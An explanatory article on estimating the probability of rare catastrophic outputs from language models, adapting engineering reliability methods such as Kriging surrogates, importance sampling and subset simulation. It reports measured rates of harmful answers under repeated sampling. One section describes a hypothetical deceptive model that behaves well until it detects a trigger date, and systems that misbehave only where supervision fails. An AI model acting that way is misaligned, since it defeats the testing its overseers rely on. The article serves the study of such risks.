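# Estimating the probability of rare catastrophic AI behaviour with surrogate-assisted reliability methods

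## What is being estimated, and why is ordinary testing not enough?

Engineers use reliability analysis to estimate the probability that a system will fail. It is usually applied to bridges, buildings and aircraft, which fail too rarely for engineers to learn the failure rate by waiting. Engineers therefore simulate the structure under random loads and material properties. A single simulation can take hours or days, so they often fit a surrogate, a statistical model that quickly predicts the simulation's result, and run the full simulation only for inputs where that prediction is uncertain. Developers of AI systems have a similar problem. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may handle millions of requests acceptably and then give one user working instructions for a weapon. It is an open question whether reliability methods can measure how often that happens.

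The quantity of interest in both fields is a failure probability. To define it, someone has to fix an input distribution, which assigns a probability to every input that the target model (the simulation or AI system under study) might receive. They also have to fix a failure event, the exact outcome that counts as a failure. The failure probability is the chance that a random input from the distribution leads the target model to produce the failure event. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem its current form for language models. Write M for the model, D for the input distribution and C for a rule that returns 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. The task is to estimate

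p = P[C(M(x)) = 1], where x comes from D,

when p is too small for random sampling to reveal.

A change to D or C changes p, so "this model fails once in a million times" is meaningless unless both are specified. Choosing D is hard for a language model because its input can be almost any text. The grader that evaluates C may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and it can make even a loose notion of failure exact. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses the example "the model writes buggy code". GPT-4 is given the output and asked whether the code contains bugs, and a "yes" counts as the event. This makes p the probability that GPT-4 reports a bug, which may differ from the probability that the code has one.

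### Load, strength and the failure boundary

Engineers usually have more to go on than a yes or a no. Suppose a steel rod can bear 50 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and must carry a load that averages 30, with a standard deviation of 3. The rod breaks when the load reaches its strength, so the natural thing to compute is the margin

g = strength − load.

This is a performance function, whose value shows how close the system is to failure. g is positive where the structure is safe and zero or negative where it fails, following the convention in *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (Sudret, 2012). The inputs that lead to failure make up the failure region, and the edge of that region is the failure boundary. Here the boundary is the line on which load equals strength.

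If load and strength are independent and normally distributed, the margin is normally distributed too. *Reliability Study of Power Harvesting System from Sea Waves with Piezoelectric Patches* (2018) applies this textbook case to a wave-energy device. For the rod, the margin has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5, so zero lies four standard deviations below the mean and the failure probability is about 3 in 100,000. Real structures rarely allow such a calculation. Their g comes from a simulation and the boundary has no formula, so the only sure way to learn which side an input lies on is to run the simulation for that input.

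For a language model, a grader's score can serve as the performance function. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a grader that gives each answer one of five scores between 0 and 1, and counted 0.75 or more as harmful. Such a score separates a near miss from a flat refusal, though with only five levels it is a coarse measure.

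### Which prompt arrives, and which answer comes out

Sudret assumes that a simulation gives the same result whenever it runs on the same input. Language models in ordinary use don't, because they sample their output. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another, so both the choice of prompt and the sampling of the output are sources of randomness.

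The resulting probabilities can differ widely. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a certain dangerous request, the model complies with it once in 100 attempts, and it never fails on anything else. The elicitation probability of that prompt, meaning the chance that the prompt produces the failure event, is 1 in 100. The failure probability over the whole input distribution is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. If the developer switches off random sampling, the model always takes the most likely token. If that path ends in a refusal, both probabilities drop to zero, even though the model itself is unchanged.

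The overall failure probability also doesn't show how likely a particular user is to cause a failure. A model that always complies with one prompt in 100,000 and never with the rest also has a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, but anyone who finds that prompt succeeds on the first attempt. With the model that complies once in 100 attempts, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of success.

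Angell and colleagues measured the gap by giving five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. They first took only each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers per request. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B had the same share as Llama-3.1-8B for most likely answers, but its share after repeated sampling was ten percentage points lower, a difference that a test with one answer per prompt could not have shown.

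Researchers have mostly studied one source of randomness at a time, although the definition of p covers both. Wu and Hilton vary the prompt and switch sampling off. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold the prompt fixed and treat the completion as random, as do Angell and colleagues. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, pointed out that the output's randomness can be treated as extra random bits in the input, which makes the model deterministic again. This puts both sources of randomness in the input, but converting an elicitation probability into a failure probability over prompts still requires knowing how often each prompt arrives.

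### The cost of crude Monte Carlo

The obvious way to estimate p is to take n random inputs from D, run the target model on each, and divide the number of failures by n. This is crude Monte Carlo. Each run yields 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative standard error, the typical size of the error as a fraction of the true value:

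relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)).

For small p the numerator is practically 1, so an error of 10% requires n ≈ 100/p, enough runs to produce about 100 failures on average. If p is 1 in 100,000, that is ten million runs. Halving the error requires four times as many. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. At 1 in a billion, an error of 10% requires 100 billion runs.

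*Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) stresses that the accuracy of crude Monte Carlo does not depend on the number of input variables or on the shape of the failure region, which may be as irregular as a fractal. Faster methods generally give up some of this advantage.

With far fewer than 1/p runs, a test usually finds no failures. At p = 1 in 100,000, a test of 10,000 prompts finds none about 90% of the time. Zero failures in n independent runs still gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the chance of that result, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. (For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.) This bound should not be read as an estimate of p. Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review for drug-safety specialists, regulators require it for side effects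 that no trial participant showed, even though it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

The upper bound that a failure-free test puts on the failure probability is often uncomfortably high. Ten thousand clean runs are still consistent with a failure probability of 3 in 10,000, and at that rate a service with a million requests a day would average 300 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean runs. These bounds also hold only if test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones and the grader misses nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same caution about medical trials, saying that readers should establish how thorough the detection was before treating "zero events detected" as evidence of safety.

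### Sampling where failures are common

Because the number of runs grows as 1/p, engineers turn to two kinds of remedy, which *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) names as surrogate modelling and variance reduction. The best-known form of variance reduction is importance sampling, and it needs no surrogate. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution, the proposal, under which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution, q(x) its probability under the proposal, and 1[x fails] a marker that equals 1 for a failing input and 0 otherwise. Then

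p = Σ f(x) · 1[x fails] = Σ q(x) · (f(x)/q(x)) · 1[x fails].

The right-hand side is an average over draws from the proposal in which each failure counts with weight f(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a single prompt causes all the failures, always fails, and has probability 1 in 100,000 under f:

- Crude Monte Carlo: ten million draws from f, about 100 failures of weight 1, estimate 100/10,000,000 = 0.00001.
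- Importance sampling with q = 1/2 for that prompt: 100 draws, about 50 failures of weight 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, estimate 50 × 0.00002/100 = 0.00001.

Both have a relative standard error of 10%, and the second costs a hundred-thousandth as much.

In this example, the tester already knew which prompt fails. Beck and Zuev show that the best proposal is the original distribution restricted to the failure region. One draw from it would give p exactly, but writing it down requires knowing p. In practice, testers have to guess at it, and a bad guess can produce no failures or weights that vary wildly. The proposal must also give some probability to every input that can fail. If it leaves out part of the failure region, the estimate comes out too low, and the sample may not reveal the gap. The identity also applies to outputs. Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and sample answers from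 a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then reweight each answer by its probability under the original model.

### Why anyone wants the number

The most obvious reason ordinary testing is not enough is the scale of use. OpenAI's head of consumer products put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. If each user sent only one prompt a week, a failure probability of one in a billion per prompt would still produce at least one failure in about 70% of weeks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) frames the deployment question as the chance that at least one of n queries brings out the behaviour. For independent queries that each have probability p of doing so, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to np only while np is well below 1. For example, a million queries at one in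 a million give one failure on average, but a 63% chance of at least one. Dorman and colleagues add that safety training makes the problem harder to see, because it makes once-frequent bad outputs so rare that tests miss them, though they still occur in mass use.

Hilton gives more weight to a change in inputs. An event that is very unlikely under the tester's input distribution can become common under another, for instance once users start looking for it. The extreme case is a system that misbehaves only when it is safe for it to do so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists low-probability estimation as a research area for this reason. Its *Probabilistic Methods* explains that systems that intend to subvert human supervision may attempt harm only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail, and that small benchmarks cannot measure such rare events.

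Hilton describes a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032 and behaves well until it finds them. A tester who changes the dates on some newspaper articles will probably leave inconsistencies that a capable model can detect. But the tester could randomise details, such as the president's name, so that the distribution includes a convincing document, and then estimate the small probability of the trigger without finding that document. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that even a rough estimate would be enough, because a benign model does not produce a complicated harmful plan by accident, while a deceptive one will occasionally treat a test as real.

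The argument depends heavily on the distribution being wide enough. If the distribution gives the trigger no probability, the correct estimate is zero, and that estimate offers no protection. When a listener asked why a probability under ordinary inputs should represent adversarial ones, Hilton replied that testers would still have to come up with plausible situations, as they do in any adversarial training, though he doubted that this was a very good answer.

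A rare event is not necessarily catastrophic. An event is rare if it has a low probability under D, whereas ARC defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Much of the experimental work concerns rare but harmless events, because researchers can check the estimates by brute force. Wu and Hilton estimate how often a tiny model's most likely next token is an arbitrary word such as "tree", and Dorman and colleagues estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes one that is very hard to read. Harmful outputs are also not always rare. The most likely answer from Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest of the five models that Angell and colleagues tested, was harmful for 16.6% of the requests.

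The more severe the outcome, the smaller p must be. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance of even one catastrophic output over a trillion requests, which is under three years of service at a billion requests a day. Then p must stay below about 1 in 100 trillion. Showing this at 95% confidence by ordinary testing alone would take 300 trillion test runs with no catastrophic output, or 300 for every request the model would serve.

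## How do engineers find a failure probability with few runs?

Importance sampling needs a good guess about where the failures are, and engineers can get one from a surrogate. The surrogate only has to get the sign of the performance function g right, because the failure probability depends only on that sign. If it predicts a margin of 40 for a bridge whose true margin is 90, the bridge is still correctly counted as safe. *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) takes it as the premise of the whole field that engineers should run the full model where the sign of g is in doubt and use the surrogate everywhere else.

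### A prediction with an error bar

Engineers need a surrogate that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, so that they can tell where the sign is in doubt. They usually use a Gaussian process, which they call Kriging.

It starts from a prior, a description of g before any runs. The prior treats the value of g at each input as an unknown with a normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation s. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs x and x′ vary together. Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011), in *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*, give the most widely used form:

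k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−Σ ((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/ℓᵢ)²).

The length-scale ℓᵢ sets how far input i can change before a run stops being informative. Two beams with nearly the same load and thickness get nearly the same predicted g, while a run on one beam has little effect on the prediction for a very different beam.

After n runs with results y, the rules of conditional probability turn the prior into a posterior, again normal at every input. Its mean μ and standard deviation σ, in the noise-free form that Moran and Morato use in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning* (2026), are

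μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = s² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x).

K is the table of covariances among the n runs, and k(x) lists the covariances between the new input and each of them. With a single run, whose output is y₁, the formulas simplify to μ = m + r(y₁ − m) and σ = s√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the new input and the old one. If m = 3, s = 2 and the run returned 1, the surrogate predicts exactly 1 at the run itself, with a standard deviation of zero. Half a length-scale away, r is 0.78, and the surrogate predicts 1.44 with a standard deviation of 1.25. Two length-scales away, r is 0.02, and the prediction and standard deviation are close to m and s, at about 3 and 2.

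This deviation comes from having made too few runs, not from the randomness of loads and materials, and further runs reduce it. The beginners' tutorial *Gaussian Processes Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses the standard terms "epistemic" for uncertainty that more information can remove and "aleatory" for the randomness that stays. The accuracy of the deviation also depends on the values of m, s and ℓ. Engineers usually fit these to the same few runs by picking the values that make the observed results most probable. If the fitted length-scales are too long, the deviations far from any run will be too small.

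### AK-MCS step by step

Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, joined the Gaussian process to crude Monte Carlo in a method that engineers still use as the reference. The procedure is short:

1. Draw a large pool of candidate inputs from the input distribution, without running the target model on them.
2. Run the target model on a few inputs.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to all runs so far.
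4. Compute μ and σ for every candidate, and from these a score, the learning function.
5. Run the target model on the candidate with the best score, add the result to the data and return to step 3.
6. Leave the loop when the scores meet a stopping rule or the budget runs out.
7. Count the candidates with a predicted g of zero or less, and divide by the size of the pool.

R Documentation's *Active learning reliability method combining Kriging and Monte Carlo Simulation* describes an implementation for the statistics language R. The implementation has a default pool of 500,000 candidates, starts with ten runs per input variable, and allows at most 200 runs of the target model.

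The learning function in AK-MCS is

U(x) = |μ(x)| / σ(x),

the number of standard deviations between the prediction and the failure boundary. If μ is positive, the surrogate classifies the candidate as safe, and this is a mistake if the true g is zero or less. For a normal distribution the chance of that is Φ(−U), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. By symmetry the same formula holds for candidates with a negative μ. The candidate with the smallest U is therefore the one whose classification is most likely to be wrong, and *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) states the selection rule directly in those terms.

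Suppose the pool has three candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted mean μ | Deviation σ | U | Chance of misclassification Φ(−U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.1% |
| B | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 30.9% |
| C | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 9.1% |

The next run goes to B. A is almost as close to the boundary, but its small deviation leaves little doubt that it is safe. C has by far the largest deviation, but also a comfortable predicted margin. Say the run on B returns +0.1. The surrogate had wrongly predicted that B would fail, and after the refit B counts as safe with no remaining doubt. The new result also shifts the predictions for A and C if they lie within about a length-scale of B.

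The usual stopping rule ends the loop once U is at least 2 for every candidate. In the example, C's U is still below 2, so C gets the next run unless the refit has changed its score. At U = 2 the chance of misclassification is Φ(−2), or 2.28%, which is the most the rule allows for any one candidate. Nearly all candidates lie far from the boundary and have a much larger U, so the surrogate misclassifies a far smaller share overall. If a million candidates all had a U of exactly 2, it would misclassify about 22,800 of them, far more than the 1,000 true failures expected at a probability of 1 in 1,000. Moustapha and colleagues call the rule extremely conservative in practice, because a few candidates with U below 2 can keep the loop running after the estimate has stopped changing.

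Other stopping rules use the estimate itself. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, sums Φ(−U) over the whole pool to get the expected number of misclassified candidates, then divides by the number of predicted failures. The loop ends when this ratio stays at or below 2% for two rounds. A simpler option is to stop when the estimated probability stabilises, though this can happen too early if the first surrogate was poor.

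The final count has a second source of error, because the pool is a random sample. The relative standard error from this source follows the crude Monte Carlo formula, with the pool size in place of the number of runs. The R implementation has a target of 5%, which a pool of 500,000 candidates meets for failure probabilities down to about 8 in 10,000. For smaller probabilities, the program draws a bigger pool and starts again. A probability of 1 in 100,000 requires 40 million candidates, which is practical only because the program evaluates them with the surrogate rather than the simulation.

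### Near the boundary or into the unknown

U has an older rival. In 2008 Bichon and colleagues published efficient global reliability analysis, or EGRA, which selects runs with the expected feasibility function. If G(x) stands for the surrogate's normal distribution at x, the function is

EFF(x) = E[max(0, ε − |G(x)|)], with ε = 2σ(x).

EFF measures how far g is likely to lie inside a band that extends two standard deviations to each side of the failure boundary. It is 0.008 for A, 0.45 for B and 1.10 for C, so EGRA would run C where AK-MCS runs B. The two methods differ because doubling both μ and σ doubles EFF but leaves U, which is a ratio, unchanged. EFF therefore tends to favour inputs with large uncertainty. EFF also has the units of g, so the strictness of EGRA's stopping threshold of 0.001 varies between problems, while U = 2 means the same in all of them.

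Moran and Morato treat the choice between B and C as a conflict between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means running inputs with a small |μ|, to sharpen the boundary already found. Exploration means running inputs with a large σ, in case there is another failure region. B is better than A on both counts, so no sensible rule would pick A. U and EFF each settle the choice between B and C with a fixed formula that the engineer can't adjust. Moran and Morato propose rules that change as the runs accumulate. One moves steadily from exploration to exploitation over the first 50 selections. Another explores while the estimated failure probability is still fluctuating and exploits once it stabilises.

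The comparison covered eleven rules on six problems with two to eight inputs, repeating each from 15 random starts. A portfolio that switches among several existing learning functions ranked first, and the scheduled shift ranked second. EFF was seventh and U tenth. U did worst on a test function with four separate failure branches, where more than half of its attempts failed to get within 0.1% of the true probability in 200 runs. The best rule on that function needed a median of 125 runs. Yet U had the best average rank on an eight-input model of a vibrating structure. The error targets were also very tight on most problems, so a low rank often means that a rule was slow to refine an estimate that was already usable. For an engineer who only wants the right order of magnitude, the choice of learning function probably matters less than the ranking suggests.

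Another test had 40 inputs and a failure probability of about 2 in 1,000. For roughly the first 75 selections, every rule had a relative error near 100% because the surrogate had not yet captured the failure region. The errors then dropped sharply between selections 75 and 150. An engineer who stopped at run 70 because the estimate looked stable would have reported a failure probability of practically zero.

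### When the surrogate is wrong

The last step of AK-MCS counts predicted failures, so the estimate equals

true probability − probability of false safes + probability of false alarms.

A false safe is a failing input that the surrogate classifies as safe, and a false alarm is a safe input that it classifies as failing. Enlarging the pool of candidates reduces sampling error but doesn't correct either kind of misclassification. Suppose a structure buckles with probability 6 in 10,000, cracks with probability 4 in 10,000, and never does both. Its true failure probability is 10 in 10,000, but if the surrogate has captured only the buckling, the estimate approaches 6 in 10,000 as the engineer adds candidates.

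The stopping rule offers limited protection because U comes from the same surrogate. Far from all runs, the prediction falls back to the overall mean m, which engineers usually fit to mostly safe results. In the earlier example, with m = 3 and s = 2, U is 1.5 in such regions, so engineers following the rule would correctly add more runs. If the fitted s were 1.4, U would be 2.1 and the loop could end without exploring them.

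Yeh tested this on problems with 2 to 100 inputs. In 198 full runs, the surrogate missed at least one failure mode (a separate way of failing, such as the cracking above), meaning that its probability for that mode was off by more than a factor of two. All 198 runs underestimated the total failure probability. In 181 of them, the budget ran out before the procedure met its stopping rule, which would have warned the engineer. The other 17 met the rule with estimates between 38% and 89% of the true value. Searching the continuous input space with a gradient-based optimiser was especially risky, missing a mode in 59 of 60 runs on three problems with several modes. Selecting from a pool, as AK-MCS does, was safer but produced 13 of the 17 underestimates that met the stopping rule. Moran and Morato found a milder form of the problem on the four-branch function, where U left the surrogate with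 a small computed uncertainty about the failure probability while the actual error was still relatively large.

Dubourg and colleagues object to the practice in general terms, saying that it is often difficult or impossible to quantify the error from replacing the model. Their remedy is to use the surrogate only to choose where to sample and to let true runs decide the estimate. Let π(x) = Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x)) be the surrogate's probability that input x fails. The proposal distribution for importance sampling is the original distribution f(x) multiplied by π(x) and rescaled:

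q(x) = π(x) f(x) / A, where A is the average of π(x) over f.

Putting this into the importance sampling identity gives

p = A × (average over draws from q of 1[x fails]/π(x)).

The first factor needs only the surrogate, whose predictions take little compute, so the engineer can calculate it from millions of them. The second factor is a correction calculated from true runs. It is below 1 if the surrogate overestimates the failure probability and above 1 if the surrogate underestimates it.

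For example, suppose one group of inputs has probability 0.001 and π = 0.9, and all of them fail. A second group has probability 0.01 and π = 0.1, and 5% of them fail. All other inputs are safe and have π = 0. The true failure probability is then 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0015.

- Surrogate alone: it classifies the first group as failing and the second as safe, so the estimate is 0.001, a third too low.
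- Surrogate with correction: A = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019. Of 190 true runs drawn from q, about 90 land in the first group and all fail, and 100 land in the second, where 5 fail. The correction is (90/0.9 + 5/0.1)/190 = 150/190, and the estimate is 0.0019 × 150/190 = 0.0015.

The corrected estimate is right on average even with a poor surrogate, provided π is above zero wherever failures occur. But if the surrogate gives a failing region a π of one in a million, draws from q will almost never land there, so true runs will rarely correct the error and nearly every estimate will be too low. The average is still right because a very rare draw with an enormous weight makes up the difference.

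*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) addresses this weakness by mixing some draws from the original distribution into the proposal. Their share starts at 30% at most and shrinks as runs accumulate, but slowly enough that every region would eventually be visited if the runs continued indefinitely. With only 500 runs, the mixing alone does little for very rare regions. At most 150 runs would come from the original distribution, and the chance that any of them hits a region of probability 1 in 100,000 is about 0.15%. Finding such a region sooner depends on the surrogate, which assigns a higher π where its deviation is large.

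Renganathan and Booth also reduce the number of runs needed by using the same runs to fit the surrogate and to correct its estimate. Earlier methods used a separate set for each. Their estimate is the failure probability according to the surrogate plus a weighted average of the differences between the actual and predicted results of the true runs. On a rotating shaft with five random inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 in a million, the estimate came close to the reference value in fewer than 100 runs. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 21 million runs for a 10% error.

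Using the same runs to fit the surrogate and to correct it weakens the correction. A noise-free Gaussian process reproduces its training data exactly, so the difference between actual and predicted results is zero at every run already used in the fit. Only runs made since the last fit, five at a time in these experiments, can reveal an error in the surrogate. The accuracy on the shaft therefore probably comes more from a good surrogate than from the correction. The tests used two to five inputs, all continuous, and Renganathan and Booth list discrete inputs and high dimension among the method's limitations.

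### Down to one in a billion

AK-MCS needs a very large candidate pool when failures are extremely rare. Estimating a probability of one in a billion with a 5% sampling error would take 400 billion candidates, too many to evaluate even with a surrogate. A smaller pool may contain no failing inputs, leaving AK-MCS with no candidates near the relevant boundary to select. *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023) notes that candidates are generally sparse in the outer regions of a Monte Carlo sample, which is where very rare failures lie.

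Razaaly and Congedo (2020), in *Extension of AK-MCS for the efficient computation of very small failure probabilities*, change how the candidate pool is generated. They transform the inputs so that each follows a standard normal distribution, then draw candidates from a normal distribution with the same centre but a different standard deviation, which the algorithm adjusts as it runs. For example, if a system with one input fails when that input exceeds 6, the failure probability is about one in a billion under the standard normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 3, 2.3% of candidates exceed 6, and importance weights correct the estimate for the change in distribution. They demonstrated the method on formulas with two to eight inputs, several failure regions and failure probabilities from one in a million to one in a billion.

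Stretching every input in this way works less well as inputs are added. With a standard deviation of 3, the mean squared importance weight grows by a factor of about 2.2 per input. It reaches roughly 500 with eight inputs and exceeds 10³³ with a hundred, at which point a few draws would dominate any estimate.

Engineers can also shift the pool instead of stretching it. For a truss with 11 inputs and a failure probability near 5 in 100 million, Yeh centred the pool on the most probable failing input. A million candidates then gave a sampling error of about 0.25%. A crude pool would need about three trillion to match that. Shifting works well when there is a single most probable failing input and the engineer can find it. If there are several failure regions, a pool centred on one may include few candidates from the others. Subset simulation, which reaches a rare event through a chain of less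 rare ones, doesn't need a point to centre on and can also supply the candidates.

### A benchmark of 39 strategies

Papers in this field usually introduce a new method and test it on a few examples that suit it. Moustapha and colleagues ran a broader comparison and split each method into four interchangeable parts: the surrogate, the sampling method that uses it to estimate the failure probability, the learning function and the stopping rule.

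The three surrogates were an ordinary Gaussian process, polynomial chaos expansion (a weighted sum of polynomials in the inputs), and PC-Kriging (a Gaussian process whose mean is such a sum). Combining the two Gaussian process types with three sampling methods (crude Monte Carlo, importance sampling and subset simulation), two learning functions (U and EFF) and three stopping rules gave 36 strategies. Polynomial chaos expansion has no built-in standard deviation for its predictions, so it used its own learning function, which added three more strategies.

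The 20 problems had between 2 and 100 inputs and failure probabilities from about 3 in 100 down to 1.3 in 10 million. Eighteen were formulas and two were simulations of a 172-bar transmission tower. With up to 15 repetitions each, and two sampling methods without a surrogate for comparison, there were more than 12,000 solved cases. Each strategy started with 10 runs or two per input, whichever was more, and could add up to 100 plus ten per input, so the maximum was 130 runs for a problem with two inputs and 1,300 for one with 100.

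No strategy was best in every case. PC-Kriging with subset simulation came first in both main rankings. The most efficient strategy combined it with the learning function EFF and a rule that stops when the estimate is stable, and needed at most twice the smallest successful number of runs in 69% of cases. The most accurate combined it with the learning function U and a stricter stopping rule. Across all combinations, U did better than EFF, whose performance declined as the number of inputs grew. This doesn't directly contradict Moran and Morato's low ranking of U, because they varied only the learning function and required much smaller errors.

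As expected, the two methods without a surrogate needed the most model runs. They were also less accurate than more than half of the surrogate strategies. Because a surrogate is so quick to evaluate, Moustapha and colleagues could give subset simulation 100,000 samples per step, compared with 1,000 when it ran directly on the model. The gain in sampling accuracy often outweighed the surrogate's own error.

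For most problems, the median error in the reliability index β over all strategies was below 1%. The index expresses a failure probability p as a number of standard deviations, p = Φ(−β), and a small error in β can produce a much larger error in p. The steel rod, for example, has a failure probability of 3 in 100,000, which gives β = 4. Lowering β by 1%, to 3.96, raises the probability by 18%. The ranking by number of runs accepted errors of up to 5% in β, and lowering β by 5%, to 3.8, makes the probability 2.3 times the true one. This is accurate enough for engineers who need only the order of magnitude.

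The hardest cases included a problem with two inputs, four disconnected failure regions and a failure probability of 8 in 10 million, and another problem with 100 inputs. Importance sampling around a single point failed on both, even when it used the true function instead of a surrogate. Moustapha and colleagues conclude from such checks that the surrogate was never the main cause of failure. Yeh's missed modes show that this isn't true for every problem and way of selecting runs.

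The best evidence for combining PC-Kriging, subset simulation, U and the stricter stopping rule comes from a blind challenge that TNO, a Dutch research organisation, held in 2019. The nine groups could not see the functions and could only submit inputs to a server, which returned the values of g. This combination was both the most accurate and the most efficient entry on 24 of 27 problems.

These results come from problems with at most 100 numerical inputs. The ordinary Gaussian process performed poorly on problems with 20 or more. Moustapha and colleagues left out problems with hundreds or thousands of inputs because those would need special treatment.

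## How does subset simulation reach very small probabilities?

Subset simulation was part of the best combinations in the benchmark by Moustapha and colleagues, but it also works without a surrogate and with far more than 100 inputs. Au and Beck introduced it in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) and tested it on a vibrating oscillator and a five-storey building in an earthquake. The force at each moment of an earthquake is a separate input, so such problems can easily have a thousand inputs, as Zuev points out in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015).

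The method writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. Zuev illustrates this with a run of heads from a fair coin. Twenty heads in a row have a probability of about one in a million, so a tester would need millions of attempts to measure it directly. But after any run of heads, the chance of one more is 1/2, which a few hundred flips can establish, and multiplying twenty such factors gives the answer. In general, let F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ be events, each contained in the one before, with failure itself as the last. Then

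p = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁),

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of F₂ given that F₁ has occurred.

For a structure, each intermediate event is the margin being below a threshold, and the thresholds get lower at each step. The steel rod described earlier has a margin that averages 20 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 5. Its margin is below 13.6 with probability 1 in 10, below 8.4 with probability 1 in 100, below 4.5 with probability 1 in 1,000, and below 1.4 with probability 1 in 10,000. About 32% of the rods with a margin below 1.4 break, so the failure probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or about 3 in 100,000.

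### Refilling each level

Engineers don't know these thresholds in advance. Subset simulation sets them as it goes, using the values of the performance function g:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the input distribution and run the target model on each.
2. Set the first threshold so that the worst tenth of the sample, the 100 inputs with the lowest g, lies at or below it.
3. Discard the other 900 inputs. Starting from the 100 that remain, the seeds, generate 900 new inputs that also lie at or below the threshold.
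4. Set the next threshold at the worst tenth of the new sample, and repeat.
5. Once at least a tenth of a sample fails, take the share that fails and multiply it by 0.1 for every threshold set so far.

Step 3 is the difficult one. At the fifth level, only one random input in 100,000 would be bad enough to keep, so drawing fresh inputs from the original distribution is hopeless. Au and Beck use a Markov chain instead, which is a sequence of inputs in which each is a random modification of the one before. Engineers first transform the inputs so that each follows an independent standard normal distribution. One move of the chain then goes as follows:

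- For each input variable, propose a new value close to the current one.
- If the new value is more probable than the old one under the standard normal distribution, accept it. If it is less probable, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities. A change from 2.0 to 2.5, for example, has a ratio of 0.32. After a rejection, the variable keeps its old value.
- Run the target model on the resulting candidate. If its g is at or below the current threshold, the candidate is the next input in the chain. Otherwise the chain stays where it is, and the old input counts a second time.

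Nine such moves from each of the 100 seeds bring the sample back to 1,000. The density ratio keeps the new inputs in the same proportions as the original distribution, and the check on g keeps them below the threshold. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) explains that subset simulation can keep each chain in full because the seeds already follow the right distribution. Other Markov chain methods usually discard the first part of each chain because the starting point is arbitrary.

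Accepting or rejecting the change to each variable separately makes the method usable with many inputs. Suppose there are 100 variables and the proposed changes have a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary Metropolis step, which accepts or rejects all the changes together, would typically have a density ratio around e⁻⁵⁰, so it would almost never move. With separate decisions, about 70 of the 100 variables change at each move.

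### The cost of one in a million

If each level has a conditional probability of 0.1, a failure probability of one in a million is the product of six factors. With 1,000 samples per level, the first level requires 1,000 runs of the target model and each of the other five requires 900, for a total of 5,500.

Each factor is a share estimated from 1,000 samples. If these were independent, the crude Monte Carlo formula would give a relative standard error of √(0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)), or 9.5%. But inputs from the same chain resemble each other, and some are exact repeats, so they carry less information. The usual correction multiplies the squared error by 1 + γ, where γ is a correlation factor. At γ = 3, the 1,000 samples are worth only 250 independent ones and the error of a single factor rises to 19%. If the errors of the six factors are independent of each other, their squares add up:

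relative standard error ≈ √(6 × 0.009 × (1 + 3)) = √0.216 ≈ 46%.

This slightly overstates the error, because the first 1,000 draws are independent. Leaving γ out of the first factor gives 43%. For an error of 46%, crude Monte Carlo would need 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.216), or about 4.6 million runs, more than 800 times as many as subset simulation.

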